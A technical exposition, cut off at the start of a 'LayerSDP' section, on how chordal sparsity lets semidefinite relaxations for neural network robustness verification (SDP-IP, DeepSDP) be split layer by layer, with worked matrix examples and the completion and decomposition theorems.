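# Chordal sparsity and layer-wise decomposition in semidefinite verification of neural networks

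## The verification problem and its semidefinite relaxations

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network's output has a stated property for every input in a given region. One family of methods does this with semidefinite programming, a branch of convex optimisation in which the unknown is usually a matrix. These methods give comparatively tight bounds, but they put all the network's neurons into one matrix, and solvers handle large matrices badly.

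Chordal sparsity is a property of the pattern of zero or unused entries in such a matrix. When the pattern has this property, many small overlapping matrix conditions can replace the one large condition. Feedforward networks are good candidates for this because each layer takes its input only from the layer before it. Splitting the matrix along the layers is called layer-wise decomposition.

### Robustness as a minimisation

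Most of this work concerns image classifiers and small perturbations. Call the input layer 0 and the hidden layers 1 to $L$, with $n_i$ neurons in layer $i$. Each hidden layer computes

$$x_{i+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_i x_i + b_i), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0),$$

where $W_i$ holds the weights, $b_i$ holds the biases, and the maximum applies to each neuron separately. The output $W_L x_L + b_L$ has one score per class, and the highest score decides the class.

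Now take an image $\bar{x}$ that the network classifies correctly, and let an attacker change each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$. The permitted inputs form a box around $\bar{x}$. Pick a rival class and subtract its score from the score of the correct class. The difference is a linear function of the last hidden layer, $c^\top x_L + c_0$, and the rival can never win if the smallest value of that difference over the box is positive:

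$$\gamma^\star = \min\; c^\top x_L + c_0 \quad \text{subject to the network equations and } \|x_0 - \bar{x}\|_\infty \le \varepsilon.$$

A classifier with ten classes needs nine of these minimisations per image, one for each rival.

The kink in the ReLU makes the problem non-convex. Verification is NP-complete, and Brown, Schmerling and colleagues (2022) note in *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* that every exact, or complete, verifier therefore takes exponential time in the worst case. An incomplete verifier solves an easier problem, a relaxation, whose feasible set contains every behavior of the network and possibly others. Its minimum $\gamma_D$ is therefore a lower bound on the true minimum, $\gamma_D \le \gamma^\star$.

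Because $\gamma_D \le \gamma^\star$, if $\gamma_D > 0$, then $\gamma^\star > 0$ and the image is provably safe from that rival. If $\gamma_D \le 0$, an incomplete verifier's result is inconclusive. There may be an adversarial input, or the network may be robust and the relaxation too loose to prove it. Much of the literature is therefore about tightness, meaning how close $\gamma_D$ comes to $\gamma^\star$.

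### Semidefinite programs

A symmetric matrix $M$ is positive semidefinite (PSD) if $v^\top M v \ge 0$ for every vector $v$, or equivalently if it has no negative eigenvalue. The notation is $M \succeq 0$. The smallest useful case is

$$\begin{bmatrix} 1 & a \\ a & b \end{bmatrix} \succeq 0 \quad \text{exactly when} \quad b \ge a^2,$$

so the condition can express a quadratic relation between entries that otherwise enter only linearly. The average of two PSD matrices is again PSD, so the set of them is convex.

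A semidefinite program (SDP) minimises a linear function of a matrix's entries, where the entries must satisfy linear equations and inequalities and the matrix must be PSD. A close variant has scalar unknowns and requires a matrix that depends linearly on them to be positive or negative semidefinite, which control theorists call a linear matrix inequality (LMI).

The standard solvers are interior-point methods. They start strictly inside the feasible set, add a penalty to the objective that grows without limit as any eigenvalue approaches zero, and take Newton steps on the sum while gradually weakening the penalty. The answers are accurate, but every step requires solving a linear system that couples all the constraints. On a regular computer, most general-purpose solvers are limited in practice to matrices with a few hundred rows and to a few thousand equality constraints, according to *Chordal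 and factor-width decompositions for scalable semidefinite and polynomial optimization* (Zheng, Fantuzzi and Papachristodoulou, 2021).

### From ReLU to SDP-IP

The route from networks to SDPs runs through an observation that Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, made the basis of their method. Let $x$ be a neuron and $x'$ the layer that feeds it. Then $x = \max(Wx' + b,\, 0)$ holds exactly when

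$$x \ge 0, \qquad x \ge Wx' + b, \qquad x\,(x - Wx' - b) = 0.$$

The product forces $x$ to equal either $0$ or $Wx' + b$, and the two inequalities make it the larger one. The interval constraint $l \le x \le u$ is likewise equivalent to the quadratic constraint $(x - l)(x - u) \le 0$. The whole verification problem now consists of linear and quadratic constraints.

The next step, lifting, gives each product of neurons its own variable. The vector $v = (1, x_0, x_1, \ldots, x_L)$ stacks the constant 1 and all the neurons, and the lifted matrix $P = vv^\top$ contains every neuron and every product of two neurons. $P[x_i]$ denotes the entries for layer $i$, and $P[x_i x_j^\top]$ denotes the entries for products between layers $i$ and $j$. Each quadratic constraint on $v$ is a linear constraint on $P$.

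So far this is only a change of variables. A matrix has the form $vv^\top$, with $v$ starting in 1, exactly when it is PSD, has a 1 in its top left corner and has rank one. All the difficulty of the original problem now sits in the rank condition, which is not convex, and Raghunathan and colleagues simply drop it. They write the result as a maximisation of the rival's margin and leave out the biases to keep the notation light. The minimisation below follows Batten, Kouvaros and colleagues, in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Layer-based Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Cuts*, with the layer index $i$ running from 0 to $L-1$ and $\odot$ meaning entry-by-entry multiplication:

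$$\begin{aligned}
\min_P\;\; & c^\top P[x_L] + c_0 \\
\text{s.t.}\;\; & P[x_{i+1}] \ge 0, \quad P[x_{i+1}] \ge W_i P[x_i] + b_i, \\
& \mathrm{diag}\big(P[x_{i+1}x_{i+1}^\top] - W_i P[x_i x_{i+1}^\top]\big) = b_i \odot P[x_{i+1}], \\
& \mathrm{diag}\big(P[x_i x_i^\top]\big) \le (l_i + u_i) \odot P[x_i] - l_i \odot u_i, \\
& P[1] = 1, \quad P \succeq 0.
\end{aligned}$$

Later benchmarks label this relaxation SDP-IP, after the interior-point method used to solve it. For the input layer, $l_0$ and $u_0$ are the lower and upper limits of the input box. For hidden layers, Raghunathan and colleagues computed $l_i$ and $u_i$ by propagating the box through the network with interval arithmetic. In their experiments, removing the hidden-layer bounds left more than 90% of examples uncertified.

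### A network small enough to do by hand

Take one input $x_0$ between $-1$ and $1$, and two layers of one neuron each:

$$x_1 = \max(x_0, 0), \qquad x_2 = \max(-4x_1, 0), \qquad \text{output} = \tfrac14 - x_2.$$

Since $x_1$ is never negative, $x_2$ is always 0 and the output is always $\tfrac14$. The network is safe. Interval arithmetic gives $0 \le x_1 \le 1$. The lifted matrix has four rows:

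$$P = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & p_0 & p_1 & p_2 \\ p_0 & p_{00} & p_{01} & p_{02} \\ p_1 & p_{01} & p_{11} & p_{12} \\ p_2 & p_{02} & p_{12} & p_{22} \end{bmatrix}$$

Here $p_1$ stands for $x_1$, $p_{12}$ for $x_1x_2$, and so on. SDP-IP minimises $\tfrac14 - p_2$ subject to $P \succeq 0$ and

- for the neuron $x_1$: $p_1 \ge 0$, $p_1 \ge p_0$, $p_{11} = p_{01}$
- for the neuron $x_2$: $p_2 \ge 0$, $p_2 \ge -4p_1$, $p_{22} = -4p_{12}$
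- for the intervals: $p_{00} \le 1$, $p_{11} \le p_1$.

Every genuine forward pass gives a rank-one matrix with $p_2 = 0$. But the following matrix satisfies all the constraints too:

$$P = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & \tfrac14 & \tfrac14 & \tfrac12 \\ \tfrac14 & \tfrac14 & \tfrac14 & -\tfrac14 \\ \tfrac14 & \tfrac14 & \tfrac14 & -\tfrac14 \\ \tfrac12 & -\tfrac14 & -\tfrac14 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

It has $p_2 = \tfrac12$, so the objective falls to $-\tfrac14$, and SDP-IP cannot certify a network whose output never moves.

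This matrix is a weighted average of two rank-one matrices $vv^\top$, with weight $\tfrac34$ on $v = (1, 0, 0, 1)$ and weight $\tfrac14$ on $v = (1, 1, 1, -1)$. The network can produce neither vector, since the first has $x_2 = 1$ where the network gives 0, and the second has a negative $x_2$. The quantity $x_2(x_2 + 4x_1)$, which should be zero, equals $1$ for the first vector and $-3$ for the second, but its weighted average is $\tfrac34 - \tfrac34 = 0$. Brown and colleagues identify this as the general source of the gap, since the constraints apply to the sum of the rank-one pieces and individual pieces can violate them.

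The entry $p_{02}$ of $P$, which stands for the product of the input and the last neuron, appears in neither the objective nor any constraint except $P \succeq 0$. In larger networks the same is true of all products between non-adjacent layers, and the layer-wise decomposition depends on this.

### DeepSDP

In *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints*, Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019) used methods from robust control to derive a relaxation called DeepSDP. It starts from the same sort of quadratic facts about the network, but attaches a weight, or multiplier, to each fact and looks for weights that make the facts add up to a proof, without ever forming a matrix of products. Control theorists call this technique the S-procedure.

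On the small network it comes down to one line of algebra. Two of the available facts are $x_1 - x_1^2 \ge 0$, from the interval for $x_1$, and $x_2^2 + 4x_1x_2 = 0$, from the ReLU. Give them the weights $2$ and $-\tfrac12$:

$$x_2 - \tfrac12 + 2\,(x_1 - x_1^2) - \tfrac12\,(x_2^2 + 4x_1x_2) = -\tfrac12\,(1 - 2x_1 - x_2)^2.$$

The right-hand side is never positive. On any real forward pass the term with weight $2$ is at least zero and the term with weight $-\tfrac12$ vanishes, so $x_2 \le \tfrac12$ and the output is at least $-\tfrac14$. That is the SDP-IP bound again. (Replacing each product in the identity by its entry in $P$ also shows that no feasible $P$ can have $p_2$ above $\tfrac12$, so the matrix found earlier was the worst one.)

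In general the facts come in groups, and Xue, Lindemann and Alur (2022), in *Chordal Sparsity for SDP-based Neural Network Verification*, write DeepSDP compactly as the search for permitted multipliers $\gamma$ such that

$$Z(\gamma) = Z_{\text{in}} + Z_{\text{ac}} + Z_{\text{out}} \preceq 0,$$

where $\preceq 0$ means negative semidefinite, with no positive eigenvalue. $Z_{\text{in}}$ collects the weighted facts about the input set and $Z_{\text{ac}}$ those about the activation functions, while $Z_{\text{out}}$ encodes the safety property. If such multipliers exist, the property holds for every input in the set. If none exist, the question stays open, just as with a negative lower bound. A side benefit is that the activation function need not be a ReLU: bounds on the slope of a sigmoid or tanh also yield quadratic facts.

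For the small network, with rows in the order $1, x_0, x_1, x_2$, the algebra above amounts to

$$Z = -\tfrac12 \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 & -2 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ -2 & 0 & 4 & 2 \\ -1 & 0 & 2 & 1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The entry pairing $x_0$ with $x_2$ is zero for any choice of multipliers, because none of the facts contains the product $x_0x_2$. SDP-IP solves for a matrix in which the entry between distant layers is free, whereas DeepSDP solves for multipliers, and the matching entry of $Z$ is fixed at zero. SDP-IP therefore needs a splitting theorem about filling in missing entries, and DeepSDP needs one about writing a matrix as a sum of small pieces. Zheng and colleagues present the two theorems as duals.

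*Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks* (Azuma, Kim and Yamashita, 2025) derives DeepSDP as the dual of a lifted relaxation built from the same constraints. When strong duality holds, the two have equal optimal values, and DeepSDP is exact if and only if the lifted problem has a rank-one solution. The paper's exactness guarantees cover networks with a single hidden layer, under further conditions.

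The published versions of SDP-IP and DeepSDP are still not interchangeable, because they use different constraints. Fazlyab and colleagues also allow inequalities that couple any two neurons in the network, however far apart. They found that these inequalities tightened the bounds, especially for deep networks, but each one can put a nonzero entry where a layer-wise split needs a zero.

### The linear baseline

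Semidefinite relaxations are usually compared with the triangle relaxation, a linear program (LP). It replaces the graph of each ReLU, over the interval its input can take, with the triangle bounded by the graph and the line segment joining its endpoints. The LP is fast to solve, but it relaxes each neuron separately, whereas the constraint $P \succeq 0$ couples the neurons.

Neither relaxation is always tighter than the other. In the small network, the input to $x_2$ lies between $-4$ and $0$, so the triangle reduces to the line $x_2 = 0$ and the LP proves what SDP-IP could not. Batten and colleagues make the same point about neurons that are always off, and they fix this by adding the triangle's upper edge to the SDP as a constraint.

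On networks of any width, though, the joint condition usually gives much tighter bounds. Fazlyab and colleagues bounded the largest output of random networks with ten inputs, using 100 networks for each depth. The table gives the average upper bounds (lower is tighter) and, where reported, the exact maximum from an integer program.

| Hidden layers | Exact | DeepSDP | SDP-IP | LP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
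| 1 | 1.07 | 1.12 | 1.13 | 1.81 |
| 2 | 2.04 | 2.52 | 2.74 | 7.62 |
| 3 | – | 11.08 | 12.21 | 50.60 |
| 4 | – | 47.74 | 54.15 | 368.65 |
| 5 | – | 218.8 | 266.3 | 3004.9 |

Results for trained weights look similar to those for random weights. Raghunathan and colleagues tested a handwritten-digit classifier trained with adversarial examples. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, an attack succeeded on 9% of 1,000 test images and SDP-IP failed to certify 18%, so the true share of vulnerable images lies between 9% and 18%. The LP certified none of the images.

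### One matrix for the whole network

The price is the size of the matrix. The side of $P$, and of $Z$, is

$$1 + n_0 + n_1 + \cdots + n_L,$$

one plus the number of all neurons, inputs included. The digit classifier had 784 inputs and hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 neurons, a small network even in 2018. Its lifted matrix has side 1,135 and about 645,000 distinct entries. Raghunathan and colleagues report an average of around 25 minutes per example for the SDPs in their experiments, on a four-core processor. They add that off-the-shelf solvers cannot handle the matrices that convolutional networks would produce. Both they and Fazlyab and colleagues name the structure of the network as the thing to exploit next.

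Splitting the matrix along the layers is the most direct way to do that, and it raises three questions. The first is whether the small matrices together give a bound as tight as the large one does, or a weaker bound that leaves more images undecided. The second is how much faster the solver runs, since the small matrices have to agree wherever they overlap and the equations that enforce agreement also take time to solve. The third is how much larger a network can get before the solver fails.

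## Theorems on splitting a large semidefinite constraint

Checking small blocks of a matrix does not always settle whether the whole matrix is PSD. Consider

$$\begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The 3 by 3 matrix with 0 in its top right and bottom left corners and 1 elsewhere is not positive semidefinite (PSD), although its top left and bottom right 2 by 2 blocks are. Its determinant is $-1$, so it has a negative eigenvalue. If the two corner entries are instead free, setting both to 1 gives the all-ones matrix, which is PSD.

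Entries for distant layers are zero in DeepSDP's matrix $Z$ but free in SDP-IP's lifted matrix $P$. Each case has its own theorem for splitting the semidefinite constraint. Both theorems date from the 1980s and require the pattern of entries to be chordal.

### Reading a matrix as a graph

The graph of a matrix has one vertex for each row, and an edge between vertices $i$ and $j$ if the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ matters. An entry of $Z$ matters if it may be non-zero. An entry of $P$ matters if it appears in the objective or in some constraint other than $P \succeq 0$. Diagonal entries are always treated as mattering and need no edge. We can always add edges to the graph, because an entry on an edge is allowed to be zero.

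The one-input network of the previous section has the rows $1, x_0, x_1, x_2$. Every pair has an edge except $x_0$ and $x_2$.

A clique is a set of vertices with an edge between every two of them, and it is maximal if no larger clique contains it. In the matrix, a clique corresponds to a square block with no missing entries. The small network has two maximal cliques, $\{1, x_0, x_1\}$ and $\{1, x_1, x_2\}$.

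A graph is chordal if every cycle of four or more vertices has a chord, meaning an edge between two vertices that are not neighbours on the cycle. Trees are chordal because they have no cycles, and complete graphs because they have every possible chord. The smallest non-chordal graph is a square without diagonals. *Chordal Graphs and Semidefinite Optimization* (Vandenberghe and Andersen, 2015) lists two common chordal patterns for matrices, a band along the diagonal and an "arrow" made up of the diagonal and the last few rows and columns.

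Adding enough edges makes any graph chordal, and the result is called a chordal extension. For the square, one diagonal is enough. Finding the extension with the fewest new edges is NP-complete, as Zheng and colleagues note, so software relies on heuristics. The theorems hold for any chordal extension, but a poor one makes the blocks larger than necessary. Chordal graphs also have few maximal cliques, at most $n-1$ if the graph is connected and has $n \ge 2$ vertices.

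The proofs also use the fact that every chordal graph has a simplicial vertex, meaning a vertex whose neighbours all have edges to one another. Vandenberghe and Andersen credit this result to Dirac. Deleting a vertex creates no new cycles, so the remaining graph is chordal and again has a simplicial vertex. We can therefore delete the whole graph one simplicial vertex at a time. The square has no simplicial vertex, because the two neighbours of any corner are opposite corners with no edge between them.

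### When the missing entries are zero

The decomposition theorem covers matrices like $Z$. Let $Z$ be a symmetric matrix with a chordal pattern and maximal cliques $C_1, \ldots, C_t$. Then

$$Z \succeq 0 \quad \text{exactly when} \quad Z = Z_1 + \cdots + Z_t,$$

where each $Z_k$ is PSD and is zero outside the rows and columns of $C_k$. Zheng and colleagues credit the theorem to Griewank and Toint in 1984 and Agler and colleagues in 1988.

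The simplest case is a chain of three vertices:

$$\begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix} + \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The two cliques share the middle vertex, so its diagonal entry of 2 must be split between their blocks. Each block needs at least 1, so the only possible split is 1 each. The matrix at the start of this section has the same pattern but a middle entry of only 1, so it cannot be split. If the middle entry were 3, the top left block could take any amount from 1 to 2. In an SDP, the split is an extra unknown that the solver has to find.

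One half of the theorem is immediate, because a sum of PSD matrices is PSD. For the other half, put a simplicial vertex first and write

$$Z = \begin{bmatrix} d & b^\top \\ b & C \end{bmatrix}.$$

If $d = 0$, then $b$ must be zero as well, since $Z$ is PSD, and the vertex drops out. If $d > 0$, then

$$Z = \frac1d \begin{bmatrix} d \\ b \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} d \\ b \end{bmatrix}^\top + \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & C - bb^\top/d \end{bmatrix}.$$

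The rank-one term is PSD, and its non-zero entries lie in the rows and columns of the vertex and its neighbours, which together form a clique. The remainder $C - bb^\top/d$ is also PSD, because for any vector $w$, the value $w^\top (C - bb^\top/d)\, w$ is the minimum over $s$ of the quadratic form of $Z$ at $(s, w)$, and that form is never negative.

Subtracting $bb^\top/d$ changes only entries between neighbours of the eliminated vertex. Chordality lets us choose a vertex whose neighbours are all adjacent to one another, so the subtraction creates no non-zero entry where the pattern has a zero. The remainder has the pattern of a smaller chordal graph, and the same step works on its next simplicial vertex. Repeating the step writes $Z$ as a sum of PSD pieces, each inside some clique. Assigning each piece to a maximal clique that contains it, and adding up the pieces for each clique, gives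 $Z_1, \ldots, Z_t$.

On the chain, eliminating the top vertex removes the all-ones block in the top left and leaves the one in the bottom right. This procedure is Cholesky factorisation, the symmetric form of Gaussian elimination. Vandenberghe and Andersen prove that if the pattern is chordal, some elimination order never creates new non-zeros, and that for any other pattern, every order creates them for some matrix.

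The theorem requires all the maximal cliques. Zheng and colleagues point out that leaving one out can make the decomposition impossible, even if the others cover every edge.

### When the missing entries are free

A partial matrix such as $P$ has given values on its diagonal and on the edges of its graph, and its other entries are free. Grone, Johnson and colleagues (1984) proved the completion theorem in *Positive Definite Completions of Partial Hermitian Matrices*. If the graph is chordal, some choice of the free entries makes the matrix PSD exactly when the block on every maximal clique is PSD. Dym and Gohberg had proved a version for band patterns three years earlier.

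Any diagonal block of a PSD matrix is PSD, so the condition on the blocks is clearly necessary. The surprising part is that it is enough. Take

$$X = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0.6 & x \\ 0.6 & 1 & 0.8 \\ x & 0.8 & 1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The two known blocks have determinants $0.64$ and $0.36$, so both are PSD. For neighbouring entries $c_1$ and $c_2$, Barrett, Johnson and Tarazaga, in *The Real Positive Definite Completion Problem for a Simple Cycle*, rewrite the condition that the full determinant is not negative as

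$$(x - c_1c_2)^2 \le (1 - c_1^2)(1 - c_2^2).$$

Both factors on the right are nonnegative whenever the blocks are PSD, so $x = c_1c_2$ always works. Here $c_1c_2 = 0.48$ and the right-hand side is $0.2304 = 0.48^2$, so every $x$ from 0 to 0.96 completes the matrix. If $c_1 = c_2 = 0.8$, the interval would run from 0.28 to 1, and $x = 0$ would not complete the matrix.

Grone and colleagues show that if a partial matrix has a completion with strictly positive eigenvalues, then exactly one such completion has the largest determinant, and its inverse is zero at every position that was free. For $X$, this is the completion at the midpoint, $x = 0.48$.

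Their proof fills in the missing entries one at a time. A chordal graph that is not complete always has a missing edge whose addition leaves the graph chordal. The new edge lies in a single maximal clique, and its entry is the only unknown one in that clique's block. Each step is therefore a larger version of the 3 by 3 example, with one unknown and an interval of values that make the block positive semidefinite.

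### Deriving completion from decomposition

The two theorems are dual, which means that each follows from the other through a pairing between the two kinds of matrix. Define the pairing of $X$ and $Z$ as the sum of the products of their matching entries:

$$\langle X, Z \rangle = \sum_{i,j} X_{ij} Z_{ij}.$$

If $X$ and $Z$ are both PSD, their pairing $\langle X, Z \rangle$ is nonnegative, because $Z$ is a sum of matrices $vv^\top$ and $\langle X, vv^\top \rangle = v^\top X v \ge 0$. If $Z$ is zero wherever $X$ is free, the pairing depends only on the specified entries of $X$.

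So if $X$ has a PSD completion, its pairing with every PSD matrix $Z$ of the same pattern is nonnegative. Vandenberghe and Andersen prove the converse, that if $X$ has no PSD completion, then its pairing with some PSD matrix $Z$ of that pattern is negative. Both directions hold for every pattern, chordal or not.

Now suppose that the pattern is chordal and that every clique block $X_k$ of $X$ is PSD. The decomposition theorem splits any PSD matrix $Z$ with the pattern into clique blocks $Z_k$, so

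$$\langle X, Z \rangle = \langle X_1, Z_1 \rangle + \cdots + \langle X_t, Z_t \rangle \ge 0.$$

No $Z$ gives a negative pairing, and therefore $X$ has a completion.

### How a cycle of four breaks both

Without chordality both theorems fail, and the square already shows it. Number its corners 1 to 4 in order, and take

$$X = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 & ? & -1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 & ? \\ ? & 1 & 1 & 1 \\ -1 & ? & 1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad Z = \begin{bmatrix} 1.5 & -1 & 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 1.5 & -1 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 & 1.5 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 & -1 & 1.5 \end{bmatrix}.$$

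The maximal cliques of a square are its four edges. In $X$ every edge block has a unit diagonal and off-diagonal entries of $1$ or $-1$, so it is PSD. But Barrett and colleagues give a short proof that $X$ has no PSD completion. Let $x$ be the entry for corners 1 and 3. The block on corners 1, 2 and 3 has determinant $-(x-1)^2$, which is nonnegative only if $x = 1$. The block on corners 1, 3 and 4 has determinant $-(x+1)^2$, which is nonnegative only if $x = -1$.

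A completion can fail to exist even when all four edge blocks have strictly positive eigenvalues, as they do when the edge entries are $0.8, 0.8, 0.8$ and $-0.8$. The inequality from the 3 by 3 example then requires $x$ to lie between 0.28 and 1 on one side of the square and between $-1$ and $-0.28$ on the other. If the edge entries shrink together, a completion first exists when their absolute value reaches $\sqrt{1/2} \approx 0.71$.

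The matrix $Z$ breaks the decomposition theorem. Its eigenvalues are $1.5 \pm \sqrt2$, about 0.09 and 2.91, so it is PSD. To see that it is not a sum of PSD edge blocks, pair it with $X$. The diagonals contribute $4 \times 1.5 = 6$. Each of the four edges contributes $-1$ twice, which makes $-8$. Hence

$$\langle X, Z \rangle = 6 - 8 = -2.$$

The pairing of $Z$ with $X$ is $-2$, so $Z$ is not a sum of PSD edge blocks. If it were, the pairing would be a sum of pairings between PSD blocks, which cannot be negative. The negative pairing also gives a second proof that $X$ has no PSD completion, since two PSD matrices never have a negative pairing.

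Replacing the 1.5 on the diagonal of $Z$ with $\lambda$ changes the pairing to $4\lambda - 8$, so the splitting fails for every $\lambda$ from $\sqrt2$, where $Z$ becomes PSD, up to but not including 2. Vandenberghe and Andersen build such matrices for cycles of every length $k \ge 4$, with $\lambda$ between $2\cos(\pi/k)$ and 2. Any graph that is not chordal contains one of these cycles without a chord, and setting the entries outside that cycle to zero gives a counterexample for the whole graph. Both theorems therefore hold for exactly the chordal graphs.

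A chordal extension repairs the damage. Add the edge between corners 1 and 3, so that the maximal cliques become the triangles $\{1,2,3\}$ and $\{1,3,4\}$. Eliminating corner 2 then gives

$$Z = \begin{bmatrix} \tfrac23 & -1 & \tfrac23 & 0 \\ -1 & \tfrac32 & -1 & 0 \\ \tfrac23 & -1 & \tfrac23 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix} + \begin{bmatrix} \tfrac56 & 0 & -\tfrac23 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ -\tfrac23 & 0 & \tfrac56 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 & -1 & \tfrac32 \end{bmatrix},$$

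and both pieces are PSD. The entry for corners 1 and 3 is zero in $Z$, but the pieces have $\tfrac23$ and $-\tfrac23$ there. Blocks confined to the four original edges have no such entry, and so cannot make use of the cancellation.

### Which theorem fits which program

SDPs come in pairs. The primal form has a matrix as its unknown:

$$\min_X\; \langle C, X \rangle \quad \text{subject to} \quad \langle A_i, X \rangle = b_i \;\; (i = 1, \ldots, m), \quad X \succeq 0.$$

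Its dual has one scalar unknown $y_i$ per equation, together with an LMI:

$$\max_y\; b^\top y \quad \text{subject to} \quad Z = C - \sum_i y_i A_i \succeq 0.$$

The combined sparsity patterns of $C$ and all the $A_i$ define a single graph. Where this graph has no edge, the corresponding entry of $X$ affects neither the objective nor any equation, so it is free, and the completion theorem applies to the primal. In the dual, the same entry of $Z$ must be zero, so the decomposition theorem applies. SDP-IP has the primal form once slack variables turn its inequalities into equations. DeepSDP is an LMI that requires $Z \preceq 0$, so the decomposition theorem applies to $-Z$.

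Both replacements are exact, so the split problem has the same optimal value as the original, provided that its cliques come from a chordal graph containing all the edges. However, a single constraint can make the overlay dense. Zheng and colleagues mention an SDP for dividing a graph into equal parts in which every constraint is sparse except one, whose matrix is all ones. That constraint puts an edge between every two vertices, so the only maximal clique is the whole graph.

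### A chain of layers

In a feedforward network, the constraints relate each layer to the next, and their linear terms involve the constant 1. Newton and Papachristodoulou (2022), in *Sparse Polynomial Optimisation for Neural Network Verification*, trace the chordal sparsity of verification problems to this "natural cascading structure". The grid below shows the pattern for three hidden layers. Each cell is a block of entries, marked with a cross if the block is in use and a dot if it is missing.

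| | $1$ | $x_0$ | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1$ | × | × | × | × | × |
| $x_0$ | × | × | × | · | · |
| $x_1$ | × | × | × | × | · |
| $x_2$ | × | · | × | × | × |
| $x_3$ | × | · | · | × | × |

Xue and colleagues describe the pattern as overlapping diagonal blocks with an arrow, where the arrow is the row and column of the constant.

Strictly speaking, this pattern is already a chordal extension. The constraints of SDP-IP use the square of each neuron and its products with neurons in adjacent layers, but no product of two neurons in the same layer. Two neurons in layer 1 and two in layer 2 therefore form a square without diagonals whenever the four weights between them are non-zero. Treating each layer as one unit adds the edges inside the layers, including these diagonals, and makes the graph chordal. Zheng and colleagues state both theorems for matrices partitioned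 into blocks like this, and require the graph of the blocks to be chordal.

To check that the graph is chordal, we can assign each neuron in layer $i$ the interval $[i, i+1]$ and the constant the interval $[0, L+1]$. The intervals of two neurons intersect if the neurons are in the same layer or adjacent layers, and not otherwise, while the constant's interval intersects all the others. Two vertices therefore share an edge exactly when their intervals intersect. Vandenberghe and Andersen prove that every graph defined by intersecting intervals is chordal. Intuitively, a cycle of four or more vertices without chords would have to move steadily in one direction along the number line and still return to where it started.

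Elimination leads to the same conclusion and also produces the cliques. The neighbours of an input neuron are the other inputs, layer 1 and the constant, and all of these have edges to one another, so input neurons are simplicial. Once they are gone, the neurons of layer 1 are in the same position with respect to layer 2, and so on through the network. The maximal cliques are

$$C_i = \{1\} \cup \text{layer } i \cup \text{layer } i+1, \qquad i = 0, \ldots, L-1,$$

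one for each pair of consecutive layers, and the matrix block for $C_i$ has side $1 + n_i + n_{i+1}$. For the digit classifier of the previous section, blocks of side 985, 301 and 151 replace the matrix of side 1,135. The first block is not much smaller than the original, because the input layer holds most of the neurons.

Newton and Papachristodoulou leave out the inequalities that DeepSDP allows between any two neurons because they break the chain structure. The number of these inequalities also grows quadratically with the number of neurons.

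The property under verification can have the same effect. The robustness margin involves only the last hidden layer and the constant, so it adds no edges. But a bound on gain, $\|f(x_0)\| \le \kappa \|x_0\|$, where $f(x_0)$ is the network's output, puts the input and the last hidden layer in the same expression. With three or more hidden layers, this closes the chain into a cycle of layers, like the earlier square. Adding edges from the last hidden layer to all the others makes the graph chordal, but it also adds a third layer to each block. Xue and colleagues prove that DeepSDP has a chordal decomposition for any quadratic property of the inputs and outputs, including gain bounds.

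### Getting the blocks into a solver

The clique blocks of $P$ overlap, but standard solvers require separate matrix unknowns. In 2001 Fukuda and colleagues introduced conversion methods, which rewrite a sparse SDP in a form these solvers accept. For the primal form, each clique has its own matrix, and consistency constraints make the matrices equal on shared entries. For the LMI form, the unknowns are the pieces $Z_k$, and equality constraints make them sum to $Z$ at every position.

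In the small network, SDP-IP becomes a problem in two 3 by 3 matrices, one for $\{1, x_0, x_1\}$ and one for $\{1, x_1, x_2\}$. They share the constant, the entry for $x_1$ and the entry for $x_1^2$. The worst feasible matrix of the previous section gives the blocks

$$\begin{bmatrix} 1 & \tfrac14 & \tfrac14 \\ \tfrac14 & \tfrac14 & \tfrac14 \\ \tfrac14 & \tfrac14 & \tfrac14 \end{bmatrix} \quad \text{and} \quad \begin{bmatrix} 1 & \tfrac14 & \tfrac12 \\ \tfrac14 & \tfrac14 & -\tfrac14 \\ \tfrac12 & -\tfrac14 & 1 \end{bmatrix},$$

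which agree on the shared entries $1$, $\tfrac14$ and $\tfrac14$. The product $x_0x_2$ is in neither block, and the solver never computes it. The completion theorem guarantees that a suitable value exists. In this case there is only one, $-\tfrac14$, because the rows for $x_0$ and $x_1$ are identical in the first block and must stay identical in the full matrix. The consistency constraints are essential to the guarantee: if the two blocks held different values for $x_1$, they would not be parts of any single matrix, and the minimum could fall below that of SDP-IP.

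A verifier needs only the optimal value, so it doesn't have to fill in the missing entries. Whether that value is exact can still be checked from the blocks. According to Zheng and colleagues, a PSD matrix with a chordal pattern of known entries always has a completion whose rank equals the largest rank among its clique blocks. If every block of the solution has rank one, then some completion has the form $vv^\top$, where $v$ is a forward pass through the network, and the lower bound is the true minimum.

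## Proofs for neural networks: when the split relaxation gives the same bound

The completion and decomposition theorems imply that splitting the relaxation along the layers gives the same bound, provided that the blocks come from a chordal graph covering every matrix entry in use and that they agree wherever they overlap. Some published verifiers meet both conditions. Others drop part of them to save time, which can make their bounds worse.

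### LayerSDP

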